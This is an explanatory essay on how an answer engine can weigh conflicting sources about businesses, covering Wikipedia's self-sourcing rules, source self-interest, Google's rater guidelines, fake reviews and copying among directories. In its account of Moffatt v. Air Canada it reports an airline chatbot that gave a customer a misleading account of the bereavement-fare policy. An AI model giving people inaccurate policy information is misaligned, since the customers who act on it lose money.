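The conditions match the four classes fairly well. The ban on unduly self-serving material excludes many sensitive facts, and the ban on claims about third parties excludes many external ones, such as what an inspector concluded. The authenticity condition concerns who controls the page. The last condition keeps an encyclopedia article from becoming an advertisement, but it makes little sense for a single answer about a closing time, where the owner's page may be the only good source.

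The bakery's history shows how much the rule depends on judgement. "The oldest bakery in the county" fails the rule because it is also a claim about every other bakery there. A claim to have invented the cream bun would be exceptional, and the policy requires multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims. But "a family bakery since 1921" is modest and plausible, so an editor could reasonably accept it even if it's false. The rule is therefore better at excluding grand claims than small embellishments. It offers some protection if a local historian disputes the date, because the policy includes a warning to editors about challenged claims that rest only on self-published sources.

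Under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, as worded in May 2024, an editor may be able to cite the actor's post, which implies a birth year of 1986, but can't cite the register entry for 1982, which is probably right. A post from a verified account along the lines of "today is my 50th birthday" may be usable if there is no reason to doubt it, but editors may not use public records that include personal details such as dates of birth. If independent reliable sources give different dates, editors must include all of them and may not pick the most likely one.

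The policy gives up some accuracy to protect privacy, and it keeps amateur researchers from matching a person to a namesake's birth record. An engine has the same reasons not to search registers for a private person's birthday. It can report 1986 as the year the actor gives, without calling it confirmed.

### When an entity contradicts itself

Deferring to an entity doesn't settle a fact when the entity's own channels disagree. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, two parts of the airline's website gave opposite answers.

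Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within days, but the airline refused a refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

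Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

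Rivers didn't decide that all of an entity's channels are equally good evidence. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a statement to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The decision therefore treats the bereavement page as the correct account of the policy, and makes the airline pay because a customer reasonably believed the chatbot. Who should pay for a contradiction is a separate question from which statement is true. An answer engine that has retrieved both statements can easily compare them, which a grieving customer had no reason to do.

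The case has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In an email to colleagues (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), the law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools.

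The decision also shows the difference between declaring a fact and reporting one. Moffatt's tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, which makes $1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as $1,630.36. It makes another $10 error in calculating what the outbound flight should have cost. The tribunal had the power to set the damages, so they were $650.88, even though correct arithmetic would have given $670.88. But it was only reporting what Moffatt had paid, and it got that total wrong.

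Contradictions like Air Canada's are fairly common, and Shelby (2026) warns companies in *Your Biggest AI Search Risk Is Conflicting Information About Your Brand* that such contradictions can lead AI systems to outdated facts. An AI system can often resolve a contradiction by considering how each channel gets its content.

| Channel | How the content gets there | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
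| Checkout page or contract terms | The business applies them to the sale | What a customer will pay or can claim |
| Web page about the topic | Staff write it for that purpose | Policies and regular hours |
| Claimed map listing | The owner edits it, but others can too | Address and hours |
| Product feed (a file of prices and stock sent to shopping services) | Software usually exports it from the shop's system | Recent prices and availability |
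| Old PDF, such as a menu | Somebody uploaded it once | What held when it was issued |
| Chatbot | A model composes it from other material | Finding the page that states the rule |

The engine should generally prefer the channel that the business itself acts on. If the product feed lists a cake at £18 but the checkout page charges £20, the engine should give the price as £20. It should usually trust a page written about a policy over a passing mention elsewhere or a chatbot's summary of the policy. A dated notice that a policy has changed can overturn these presumptions.

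The table doesn't settle Alder Lane's hours, because a website and a claimed listing are both reasonable places to announce them. But if either one is current, the bakery closes at 3 or at 4, and the directories' 5 p.m. is wrong. A customer who arrives before 3 would then find it open in either case. Likewise, a bereaved passenger who applied before flying would have avoided the restriction on the airline's page. An engine can recommend the cautious course, but it should also give the other answer, because someone who is free only at 3:30 might want to phone the shop instead of giving up.

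### What silence shows

Rivers also had to decide how much Moffatt would have paid at the bereavement rate. Moffatt said an Air Canada agent had put the fare at about $380 each way. The airline denied every allegation in general terms but gave no figure of its own. Rivers drew an adverse inference, the legal term for assuming that a party withheld evidence because it wouldn't have helped its case. He accepted $380 as the base fare, then added taxes and charges.

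The inference was reasonable because the airline was best placed to know the fare, the tribunal tells all parties to submit relevant evidence, and the airline gave no adequate reason for leaving it out. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but didn't produce them. From that omission, Rivers concluded only that the airline hadn't proved its defence, not that the terms favoured Moffatt.

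Silence on a website is usually much weaker evidence than an explicit statement from the owner, because nobody has asked the owner the question. The calculation for matching names works here too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of bakeries about to close don't mention it on their websites, and that 99% of bakeries staying open don't mention closing either. Finding no mention multiplies the odds of closure by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. If a rumour had put the odds at 1 to 10, they fall to about 1 to 25. The website of Anna Mae's in Ontario didn't mention closing, which was mild evidence against the closure that Google's overview announced.

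An entity's silence means more when most others in its position would speak. In Wales, food businesses must display their hygiene rating at the entrance, so a missing sticker is a reason to look up the score. Silence may also mean something where display is voluntary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if disclosure is free and believable, the best sellers will disclose, then the next best, until customers can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. This reasoning applies only if owners know that customers care and customers notice when information is missing. Those conditions may not hold for a village bakery whose owner last updated the website two years ago.

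A refusal to answer is more informative than silence, but it can have an innocent explanation. Many people keep their date of birth private because they fear identity theft, so an actor who won't give an age hasn't admitted to being older. A company that won't tell a reporter whether its product failed a safety test is closer to Air Canada's position, although its lawyers may have told it to say nothing while a case is pending. The engine should report that the company declined to answer, without suggesting that the refusal confirms a failure.

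The most harmful mistake is to treat missing information as a "no". If a customer asks whether Alder Lane's bread contains nuts and the website doesn't mention them, the engine should say so and tell the customer to ask the bakery before eating the bread.

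## Self-interest and independence, in businesses and in reviewers

For each claim a business makes, an engine has to consider what the business would gain if people believed it and it were false. A baker who posts the wrong closing time annoys her customers, but one who falsely assures them that her bread is free of nuts may sell more of it for a while.

A source has an interest in a claim if it would benefit from people believing the claim even if the claim were false. A baker has no such interest in her stated opening hours, because she benefits from people believing them only if they are right. Outsiders can have interests too. The café across the road would gain from a rumour about mice in the bakery, and a dismissed employee might enjoy spreading one.

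An independent source must have no such stake, and the entity must neither control nor pay it. The café fails only the first condition. A laboratory that a manufacturer pays to test its product isn't independent, even if the laboratory's staff are honest and don't care how the product sells.

Who pays a reviewer can greatly affect what the reviewer reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement, in which auditors were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a common pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant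 met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. It is still a good reason to check who paid for a certificate before treating the certifier as independent.

### How motive changes the weight of a claim

The calculation for matching names also works for statements. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds, is the probability that the source would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false.

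Motive mainly affects the second probability, because a company that gains from a false claim is more likely to make one. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measured. Each claim starts with a 0.50 probability of being true.

| Statement by the company | Probability of the statement if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our jacket is waterproof" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
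| Its opening hours | 0.97 | 0.05 | 19.4 | 0.95 |
| "Our jacket has a defect" | 0.30 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.98 |

Nearly every maker of a waterproof jacket advertises it as waterproof, but so do half the makers of leaky ones, so the claim is weak evidence that a jacket is waterproof. Most companies with a defective product keep quiet about it, but an admission is still the strongest evidence of the three, because companies with sound products almost never admit to a defect.

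On these figures, a missing waterproof claim is more informative than a stated one. Only 5% of the makers of waterproof jackets leave the claim out, compared with 50% of the makers of leaky ones. If a product page lists the pockets, the zip and the weight but not waterproofing, the probability that the jacket is waterproof falls from 0.50 to 0.09.

A self-interested claim is still evidence that what it says is true, as long as the ratio is above 1. It is a mistake to conclude that a jacket leaks because its maker calls it waterproof. The ratio can fall below 1, but only when dishonest sources make the claim more often than honest ones. If 20% of fraudulent shops say they are "not a scam" and 2% of honest shops do, the statement divides the odds that a shop is honest by ten.

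A company can make its claim more credible by making it easier to check. Suppose the maker names the laboratory that tested the jacket and states the water pressure it withstood. The maker has the same motive as before, but a false claim is now more likely to be caught. Fewer makers of waterproof jackets will go to this trouble, perhaps 60%, but perhaps only 4% of makers whose jackets aren't waterproof would risk it. The ratio is then 15, and the probability that the jacket is waterproof rises to 0.94.

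The starting odds matter as well. If one product in 50 has a serious defect, a ratio of 60 raises the probability of a defect from 0.02 to only 0.55. This seems too low for a formal recall notice. The input of 0.005 is too high, since companies hardly ever recall a sound product by mistake. Changing it to 0.0001 brings the result back to 0.98. Nobody has measured these probabilities for most kinds of claim, so an engine can use the method to decide which of two statements deserves more weight, but it shouldn't tell a user that a jacket has a 66% chance of keeping the rain out.

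### How people react to a source they distrust

People trust a source less when it has something to gain. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites several studies of this, including one in which people found scientific research less credible when they learned that it had private funding. It is less clear whether people lower their trust by the right amount.

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known early experiment. Yale students read articles on four disputed topics, and the researchers varied the name at the end of each article but not the text. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.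 Sixty-one students attended all three sessions and read four articles each, giving 244 cases, half with a trusted source.

Immediately after reading, the students' opinions moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones (the share that moved towards it minus the share that moved away). They learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly. They evidently took in what a distrusted source had written but did not accept its conclusion.

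Four weeks later the gap had gone, with the net change down to 12.3% for trusted sources and up to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. Psychologists call the delayed rise for distrusted sources the sleeper effect, and it has been hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to find it in seven replications with 656 participants in total. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín that found it reliably under certain conditions, such as when people had thought hard about the message. The fading influence of trusted sources has better support, since Gillig and Greenwald also saw it when their participants weren't prepared to argue back.

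The 1951 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-interest. *Pravda* had a motive to mislead Americans about submarines, but the distrusted source on the future of cinemas was a film-gossip columnist, whose main weakness was probably a lack of expertise. The effect of trust in the source also varied by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer produced a net opinion change of 36.0% and *Pravda* none, while on cinemas the columnist produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine.

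Experiments on advice separate the two better, and suggest that people who know about an interest still allow too little for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was high. Their suggested figures averaged about $20 when this arrangement was not disclosed and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Participants discounted the disclosed advice too little, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure. A label such as "sponsored" may therefore protect readers less than it appears to, and an engine that quotes a sponsored page with its label still passes on the inflated claim.

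### Statements against interest

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. If the speaker is unavailable as a witness, one exception admits a statement so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The third row of the table is based on this reasoning, and psychologists have found that ordinary people reason similarly.

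In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

*Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes two reasons to doubt a speaker. Speakers with a reporting bias know the truth but are unwilling to tell it, while those with a knowledge bias have one-sided knowledge. Students in the experiments read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. They found it more persuasive when they believed the politician had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business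 audience, because it went against what they expected to hear. A baker who sincerely believes her sourdough is the best in the county has a knowledge bias. She would probably believe this whether or not it was true, so her saying it is weak evidence.

An admission is good evidence only for the parts that count against the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man whom police had caught with cocaine in a rented car confessed, and told an investigator that the drugs belonged to Williamson. The US Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, because mixing truth with falsehood is an effective way to lie. Companies' announcements often combine admissions with claims that favour the company. Suppose a manufacturer announces that some of its kettles overheat because a supplier changed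 a part without telling anyone. An engine can treat the overheating as an admission, but the explanation shifts blame to the supplier, so the engine should attribute it to the manufacturer and look for the supplier's account.

Being candid about one matter also doesn't make a source an authority on others. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports an experiment in which laypeople thought a researcher who criticised his own work had more integrity and goodwill, but didn't rate his expertise or credibility any higher.

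Businesses sometimes admit a drawback because it makes them look good. "We often sell out by three" sounds like an apology, but it also tells customers that the bread is popular, so Alder Lane's baker might write it even if she had loaves left at closing time. An engine should still mention the warning to someone who plans to arrive at 3:30, because acting on it is little trouble for the customer.

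### What the entity can't control

Warranting theory, which Walther and Parks (2002) adapted from the media theorist A. R. Stone in *Cues Filtered Out, Cues Filtered In*, holds that people give more weight to online information about someone the harder it is for that person to manipulate. They developed it for individuals, to explain why some people who had met online were pleased when they met in person and others were disappointed. The theory predicts that an article about a job applicant will count for more than the applicant's own profile. Details that people supply about themselves but others can easily check, such as a full name, fall in between, and Walther and Parks called these partial warrants.

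Later experiments gave the theory mixed support. Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues (2008) made up Facebook profiles and varied the comments and photographs of the owner's friends. Viewers found the owner more attractive when the friends were good-looking, but the effect of the friends' comments depended on the owner's sex. Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues (2009) then set owners' self-descriptions against their friends' comments. Viewers mostly believed the friends about physical attractiveness, as the theory predicts. The friends' comments also had some effect on whether viewers thought the owner was outgoing or shy, but didn't override the owner's self-description.

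This is probably because people think they know their own personality better than their friends do. A shy person can go to a party, and friends who see them there may wrongly conclude that they are outgoing. For businesses, this result fits facts that insiders know best, such as the number of employees, where an outsider's independence doesn't make up for knowing less.

Warkentin, Woodworth and colleagues (2010) surveyed people about their lies in different online media. Respondents reported lying least on social networks, where acquaintances can contradict a false claim, and most in live chat. This is only a correlation, and it relies on people to report their own lies accurately. But it agrees with the jacket example, where a claim that others could check was better evidence than one they couldn't.

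Warranting theory describes how people judge information but doesn't show that they judge it correctly. Its test is whether the subject can control the information. A directory entry that the owner can't edit does well on this test, but it may be wrong because the owner can't correct it. Owners can also influence some third-party content, for example by buying reviews. An engine should use the test to detect self-serving claims, and look for other evidence that an outside source knows the fact.

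### Google's instructions to its raters

Google has a written policy on these questions for the contractors who rate its search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google counted about 16,000 of these raters in 2023, all employed by outside vendors. Their manual, *General Guidelines*, is dated September 11, 2025, and was still current in October 2026. Google told Search Engine Land that this edition was a minor update (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*).

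Two passages in the manual appear to conflict. In the part on reputation, Google tells raters to doubt what a website claims about itself, especially if its owner obviously stands to gain from being believed, and to look instead for independent reviews, news articles and expert recommendations. Google suggests searching for a company's name while excluding results from its own website, and it doesn't count the company's official social media pages as independent. But a few pages later, Google writes that a local business's social media profile may be "the authoritative and trusted source for what is on sale now".

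The warning is about how good or honest a company is, and every company has an interest in a favourable answer. The exception is about what a shop is selling today, which the shop itself decides, and it would gain little from advertising goods that customers won't find. The first kind of claim has a likelihood ratio like that of "our jacket is waterproof", and the second has one like that of the opening hours. Google's other examples follow the same pattern.

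| Source in Google's examples | What raters may trust it for |
|---|---|
| Local business's profile | What is on sale now |
| Shop that makes its own backpack | Information about the backpack |
| Official site of Yosemite National Park | Traffic alerts and visitor information |
| Government passport page | How to renew a passport |
| People who own a product | What it is like to use |
| News reports and independent reviews | Whether a company is reputable |

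The manual also lists sources that raters should trust less because of a conflict of interest, such as a manufacturer that "reviews" its own product or an influencer the manufacturer pays to promote it.

The backpack page is less clear-cut than the other cases. Google gives it the highest rating partly because the shop makes the backpack and so knows it best, but its explanation also mentions the shop's good reputation and the 600 user reviews on the page. The shop runs the page, so it may be able to choose which reviews appear. An engine should take the backpack's dimensions from the page and look elsewhere for evidence of whether the straps last.

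Many local shops and community groups rely on word of mouth and have little or no reputation online. Google tells raters in the manual that this is not a sign of high or low quality. A bakery without press coverage shouldn't rank below a chain just because journalists write about chains.

An engine can't adopt the manual unchanged, because raters score whole pages and an engine has to choose between individual claims. Alder Lane's website could deserve a good score overall and still exaggerate the age of the business. The exception for business profiles also depends on the business having written its own profile, and businesses don't always write their own map listings.

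### What the raters' scores affect

Google states in the manual that no single rating can directly change how a page appears in the results, so a rater who gives Alder Lane's website a low score doesn't push it down. Google says on its blog that ratings measure whether its systems are working. Raters often compare two sets of results for the same search, one from the current system and one from a version with a proposed change. Google ran 124,942 of these comparisons in 2023, according to Rijo, and released 4,781 changes to search that year.

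Google also pools the scores into a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. To convey its scale, Pandu Nayak, then a vice president at Google, testified that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the measure by about half a point. A measure this coarse can detect whether a change improves results across many searches, but not whether one village bakery has the wrong closing time.

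Google uses raters' scores to build its search system as well as to test it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies decision in the government's search monopoly case against Google, found that RankEmbed, a family of models that helps Google choose and rank pages, has two main sources of data, raters' scores and a sample of search logs. According to notes from the same litigation on the U.S. Department of Justice's website, Google sets most of its ranking signals by fitting them to data, including labels from human raters. The raters' general preferences can therefore influence which pages reach an answer engine, although no rater decides the position of a particular page.

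This makes Google's public statements accurate but incomplete. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quoted Google's John Mueller as writing that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Website owners can't rely on them to rank well, because the ranking models learn from many things besides scores. But a system that learns from people who follow the guidelines will probably pick up some of the same criteria.

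It is less clear how the scores affect the text of AI Overviews. The 2025 edition of the manual added examples of how to rate these overviews. The court found that Google uses "Search data" to train a model that helps to produce them, but the plaintiffs never established what that data was. Nothing in the decision shows that the raters' distinction between a shop's stock and its reputation carries over to the model that writes the overviews.

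### Reviewers as witnesses

Reviews are valuable because the customer has used the product and doesn't profit from its sale. A customer who stood outside Alder Lane at 3:20 knows whether the door was locked, which no directory records. According to Google's manual, experience alone can make a source trustworthy on some topics, such as how well a robot vacuum cleaner copes with pet hair. But reviewers have motives too, and they aren't a random sample of customers.

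Suppose a café serves 1,000 customers and 100 of them leave unhappy. If one in ten unhappy customers writes a review and one in 100 happy customers does, the café gets ten bad reviews and nine good ones. Every review is honest, but more than half are negative even though only a tenth of the customers were unhappy. The bias can also be positive, since a café that asks only its regulars for reviews will look better than it is.

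Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2006), in *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?*, showed the effect with a music album. Its Amazon ratings clustered at the top and bottom of the scale. But when the researchers had a group of students rate the same album, whether or not they felt strongly about it, most ratings fell in the middle. An average score on a review site is therefore a poor estimate of what the average customer thinks.

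The fact that only some customers write reviews matters less when the question is whether something happened. If an honest reviewer found the shop locked at 3:20, it was locked. But people who arrive at 3:20 and buy a loaf have no reason to mention that the shop was open, so complaints alone don't show how often it closes early.

Some reviewers have an interest in the rating, since the business may have paid them, they may work there, or they may own a competing shop next door. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found a way to detect this without judging individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but only people who had booked through Expedia could review it there, which made fakes more expensive. If hotels were faking reviews, the same hotel's ratings should differ between the two sites in the direction that would benefit whoever had a reason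 to fake them.

Independent hotels with small owners, which gain the most from a fake review and risk the least, had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than chain hotels did. Hotels near an independent competitor had more one-star and two-star reviews there. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that having such a hotel next door brought about six more fake negative ones. Hotels averaged around 120 TripAdvisor reviews, so the fakes were a minority but could change a hotel's rank. An AI should therefore give more weight to a review from a confirmed customer than to one from an unknown account, and be as suspicious of attacks as of praise.

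Google asks its raters to treat both in this way, since anyone can write a review, including the owner. It also tells them to read the reviews instead of relying on star ratings. Credible reports of fraud should count heavily against a business, but a rude clerk or one late parcel shouldn't. One example in the manual is an ordinary-looking shop that sells children's climbing frames. Customers on several websites said they had sent it money and received nothing, and a news article reported financial fraud.

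The same questions about experience and motive apply to forum posts. People who post usually give only a username, but Google doesn't rate a post lower for that if it shows knowledge. For instance, the manual gives a high rating to a forum where collectors identify fake designer handbags from photographs. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, reports that Google's public advice to website owners now counts forum discussions and customer reviews as part of a page's main content when they serve the page's purpose.

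A forum has an advantage over a review site because other members can challenge a post, and their replies stay beneath it. However, a review site may have confirmed that an account belongs to a customer, which a forum rarely does, so a company's employee can recommend its product there while posing as a satisfied customer. If several regular members describe their own experience in detail and disagree on small points, the thread is good evidence of what the product is like to use. A bare recommendation from a new account is close to worthless, even if nobody paid for it.

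### How common fake reviews are

Nobody knows the true share of fake reviews, because successful fakes look genuine. Researchers and platforms measure different substitutes for it.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied reviews that the site Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. The filter had caught about 16% of roughly 316,000 reviews of restaurants in the Boston area. Some of those were probably honest, and some fakes must have passed, so the 16% figure is less reliable than the findings about which restaurants had suspicious reviews. A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious praise if it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chain restaurants had less of it. Suspicious negative reviews became more common when a restaurant faced more competition from independent places serving similar food.

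*Investigating the Prevalence and Impact of Fake Reviews* (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2023) estimates that 11% to 15% of online shopping reviews in three common product categories were fake. The estimate depends on a model that classifies reviews by their features. Tripadvisor reported that about 1.3 million of the roughly 30 million reviews it received in 2022 were fake, or about 4%. That figure includes only the fakes the company identified, so it doesn't show that fake reviews are less common on Tripadvisor than in online shopping.

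Fake reviews are also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered buyers refunds for five-star reviews, and followed about 1,500 products promoted this way. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting reviewers. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor and that the fake reviews had misled people into buying them.

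For such a product, a favourable review is much weaker evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of honest reviews of good products are favourable, compared with 40% for poor ones. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the seller of a poor product buys one glowing review for each honest one, 70% of its reviews are favourable, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

People can't reliably detect a fake review by reading it closely. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues mixed real hotel reviews with fakes they had paid people to write. Three human judges were right between 53% and 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A simple statistical classifier was right almost 90% of the time, but it was trained on fakes from the same source, and a forger can now have a language model write reviews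 in any style. Signs outside the text are harder to forge, such as a confirmed purchase, an account with a long and varied history, or the absence of a sudden burst of praise. The platform usually has this information, but an answer engine that retrieved only the text often doesn't.

### The rules against them

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. Businesses also may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, or use threats to make a customer remove a bad one. Managers who review their own company must disclose the connection. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. However, a business may still give away its product in return for a review if it doesn't dictate whether the review is positive or negative, and people who get a product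 free tend to review it generously.

Since May 2022, European Union law has banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false reviews. Businesses that display reviews must also tell consumers whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product. An AI may learn from that statement that nobody checks. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The UK's competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

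Search engines have their own penalties. Montti (2026), in *Google Expands Review Guidelines And Warns Of Manual Actions*, reports that in July 2026 Google added more reasons why reviews on a website could lead to a manual action. A manual action is a penalty that Google's staff impose.

A ban on false reviews deters only people who fear being caught. A hotel chain with lawyers and a reputation has much to lose, but a seller who can abandon one shop name and open under another has very little. These laws therefore justify somewhat more trust in the reviews of established businesses, but hardly any more in those of an unknown online shop.

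### What a review can establish

An honest review is good evidence of what happened in the one encounter it describes, but much weaker evidence of anything the reviewer had to infer.

| Question | What honest reviews can show | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Was the bakery shut at 3:20 on a given Saturday? | That it was, if the reviewer was there | None, except the baker |
| Does it often shut early? | A hint, which grows stronger with many dated visits | Records of visits by people who didn't choose to complain |
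| What is the return policy? | How staff applied it to one customer | The current written policy |
| Is the service good? | The range of experiences, but not how common each is | A survey of all customers |
| Did the food make someone ill? | That someone fell ill after eating it | Public health investigation |
| Does the bakery have a licence? | Almost nothing | The licensing authority |
| Is the bread free of nuts? | Nothing about the next loaf | The bakery's ingredient and allergen information |

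The row about illness needs particular care because the reviewer knows the symptoms but has only guessed at the cause. If the claim is relevant and credible enough to repeat, an engine can report that a customer blamed the bakery, but it shouldn't state that the bakery poisons people.

The owner's reply can be better evidence than the review. Suppose a customer complains about the locked door and the baker answers, "Sorry, we shut at 3 on Saturdays now." She sets the hours, and she gains nothing by admitting that her website is wrong. If the reply comes from her verified account, an engine should generally prefer it to the undated 4 p.m. closing time on the website. A reply that calls the customer a liar is much less useful, since she might write that whether or not he had been there.

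## Agreement between sources, and copying among aggregators

Five directories give 5 p.m. as Alder Lane Bakery's Saturday closing time, and only the baker's website gives 4 p.m. The directories' agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they got the time independently. Five directories that each checked the sign on the bakery's door would be unlikely to misread it in the same way, but if four of them copied the fifth, a single misreading would appear in all five.

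### How one listing becomes many

Many directories license records from a data supplier, a company that compiles names, addresses and opening hours and sells them in bulk. Others scrape, using software to collect entries from other sites automatically. Delivery platforms have also built restaurant pages from menus and listings they found online, sometimes without the restaurant's agreement. Directories rarely phone every business they list, so one wrong closing time in a supplier's file can appear on many sites that seem unconnected.

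Copying can also be circular. Google fills its business profiles partly from crawled web pages, and a directory may copy a business's opening hours from its Google profile. The two then appear to confirm each other. Few of these sites give the source of a particular entry, so an engine can't detect the copying from the pages alone.

News spreads in the same way. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. The false report began in 2008, when an old article about the airline's 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced as if it were new.

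### Five directories against one page

Suppose each directory is right about closing times 70% of the time and the bakery's page is right 95% of the time. Also suppose that the bakery closes at either 5 p.m. or 4 p.m., and that both were equally likely before any source was checked. An engine compares the two times by calculating how probable the sources' statements would be if the bakery closed at 5 p.m. and how probable they would be if it closed at 4 p.m.

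| | If 5 p.m. is right | If 4 p.m. is right | Probability of 5 p.m. | Probability of 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent directories | 0.7⁵ × 0.05 = 0.0084 | 0.3⁵ × 0.95 = 0.0023 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Five copies of one feed | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

In the first row, 5 p.m. can be right only if all five directories are right and the bakery's page is wrong. Dividing 0.0084 by the sum of the two products gives a probability of 0.78 that 5 p.m. is right. In the second row, each source is as accurate as before, but the five directories provide only as much evidence as one, so the bakery's page is right with probability 0.89.

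Each independent directory multiplies the odds of 5 p.m. by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while the bakery's page multiplies the odds of 4 p.m. by 19. It therefore takes at least four independent directories to outweigh the page.

It is seldom clear which row applies, but the conflict is evidence that the directories share a feed. Five independent directories would rarely all contradict a page that is right 95% of the time, whereas five copies of one feed would do so whenever the feed was wrong. If the engine initially treats independent directories and a shared feed as equally likely, the page's closing time has a 0.87 probability of being correct. Even an initial probability of 2.4% for a shared feed makes the two closing times equally likely.

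The result doesn't depend much on there being only two possible times. If there were ten equally likely wrong times, independent directories would almost never make the same mistake, and the odds would favour 5 p.m. by about 36,000 to 1. If the directories all copied one feed, the page's time would still have a 0.89 probability of being right. The probability of a shared feed needed to make the two times equally likely would rise only to about 3%.

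### Weighting the votes

Truth discovery, or data fusion, is the task of finding the correct value when sources conflict. Computer scientists developed its main methods for databases, years before chatbots could search the web. The simplest method is majority vote, which counts every source equally and picks the most common value. It works if the sources are independent, equally accurate, and more likely to give the true value than any particular false one.

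Sources usually differ in accuracy, and nobody has a list of how accurate each one is. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, was an early method for estimating accuracy from the conflicting claims themselves. Methods of this type work in a loop:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, for example 80%.
2. For each fact, use these accuracies to calculate how probable each claimed value is.
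3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

A directory that is usually right gains weight this way, and can then outweigh two careless ones. But copying can lead the method to favour a wrong value. Suppose the five directories copy one feed for every shop in the county. They agree about everything, so the method treats their values as probably true and raises their estimated accuracy. The baker's website disagrees with them on the only fact they have in common, so its estimated accuracy falls. Each repetition makes the wrong 5 p.m. closing time look more certain.

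TruthFinder also fails to treat different values as mutually exclusive, so it can assign a high probability to each of two incompatible closing times.

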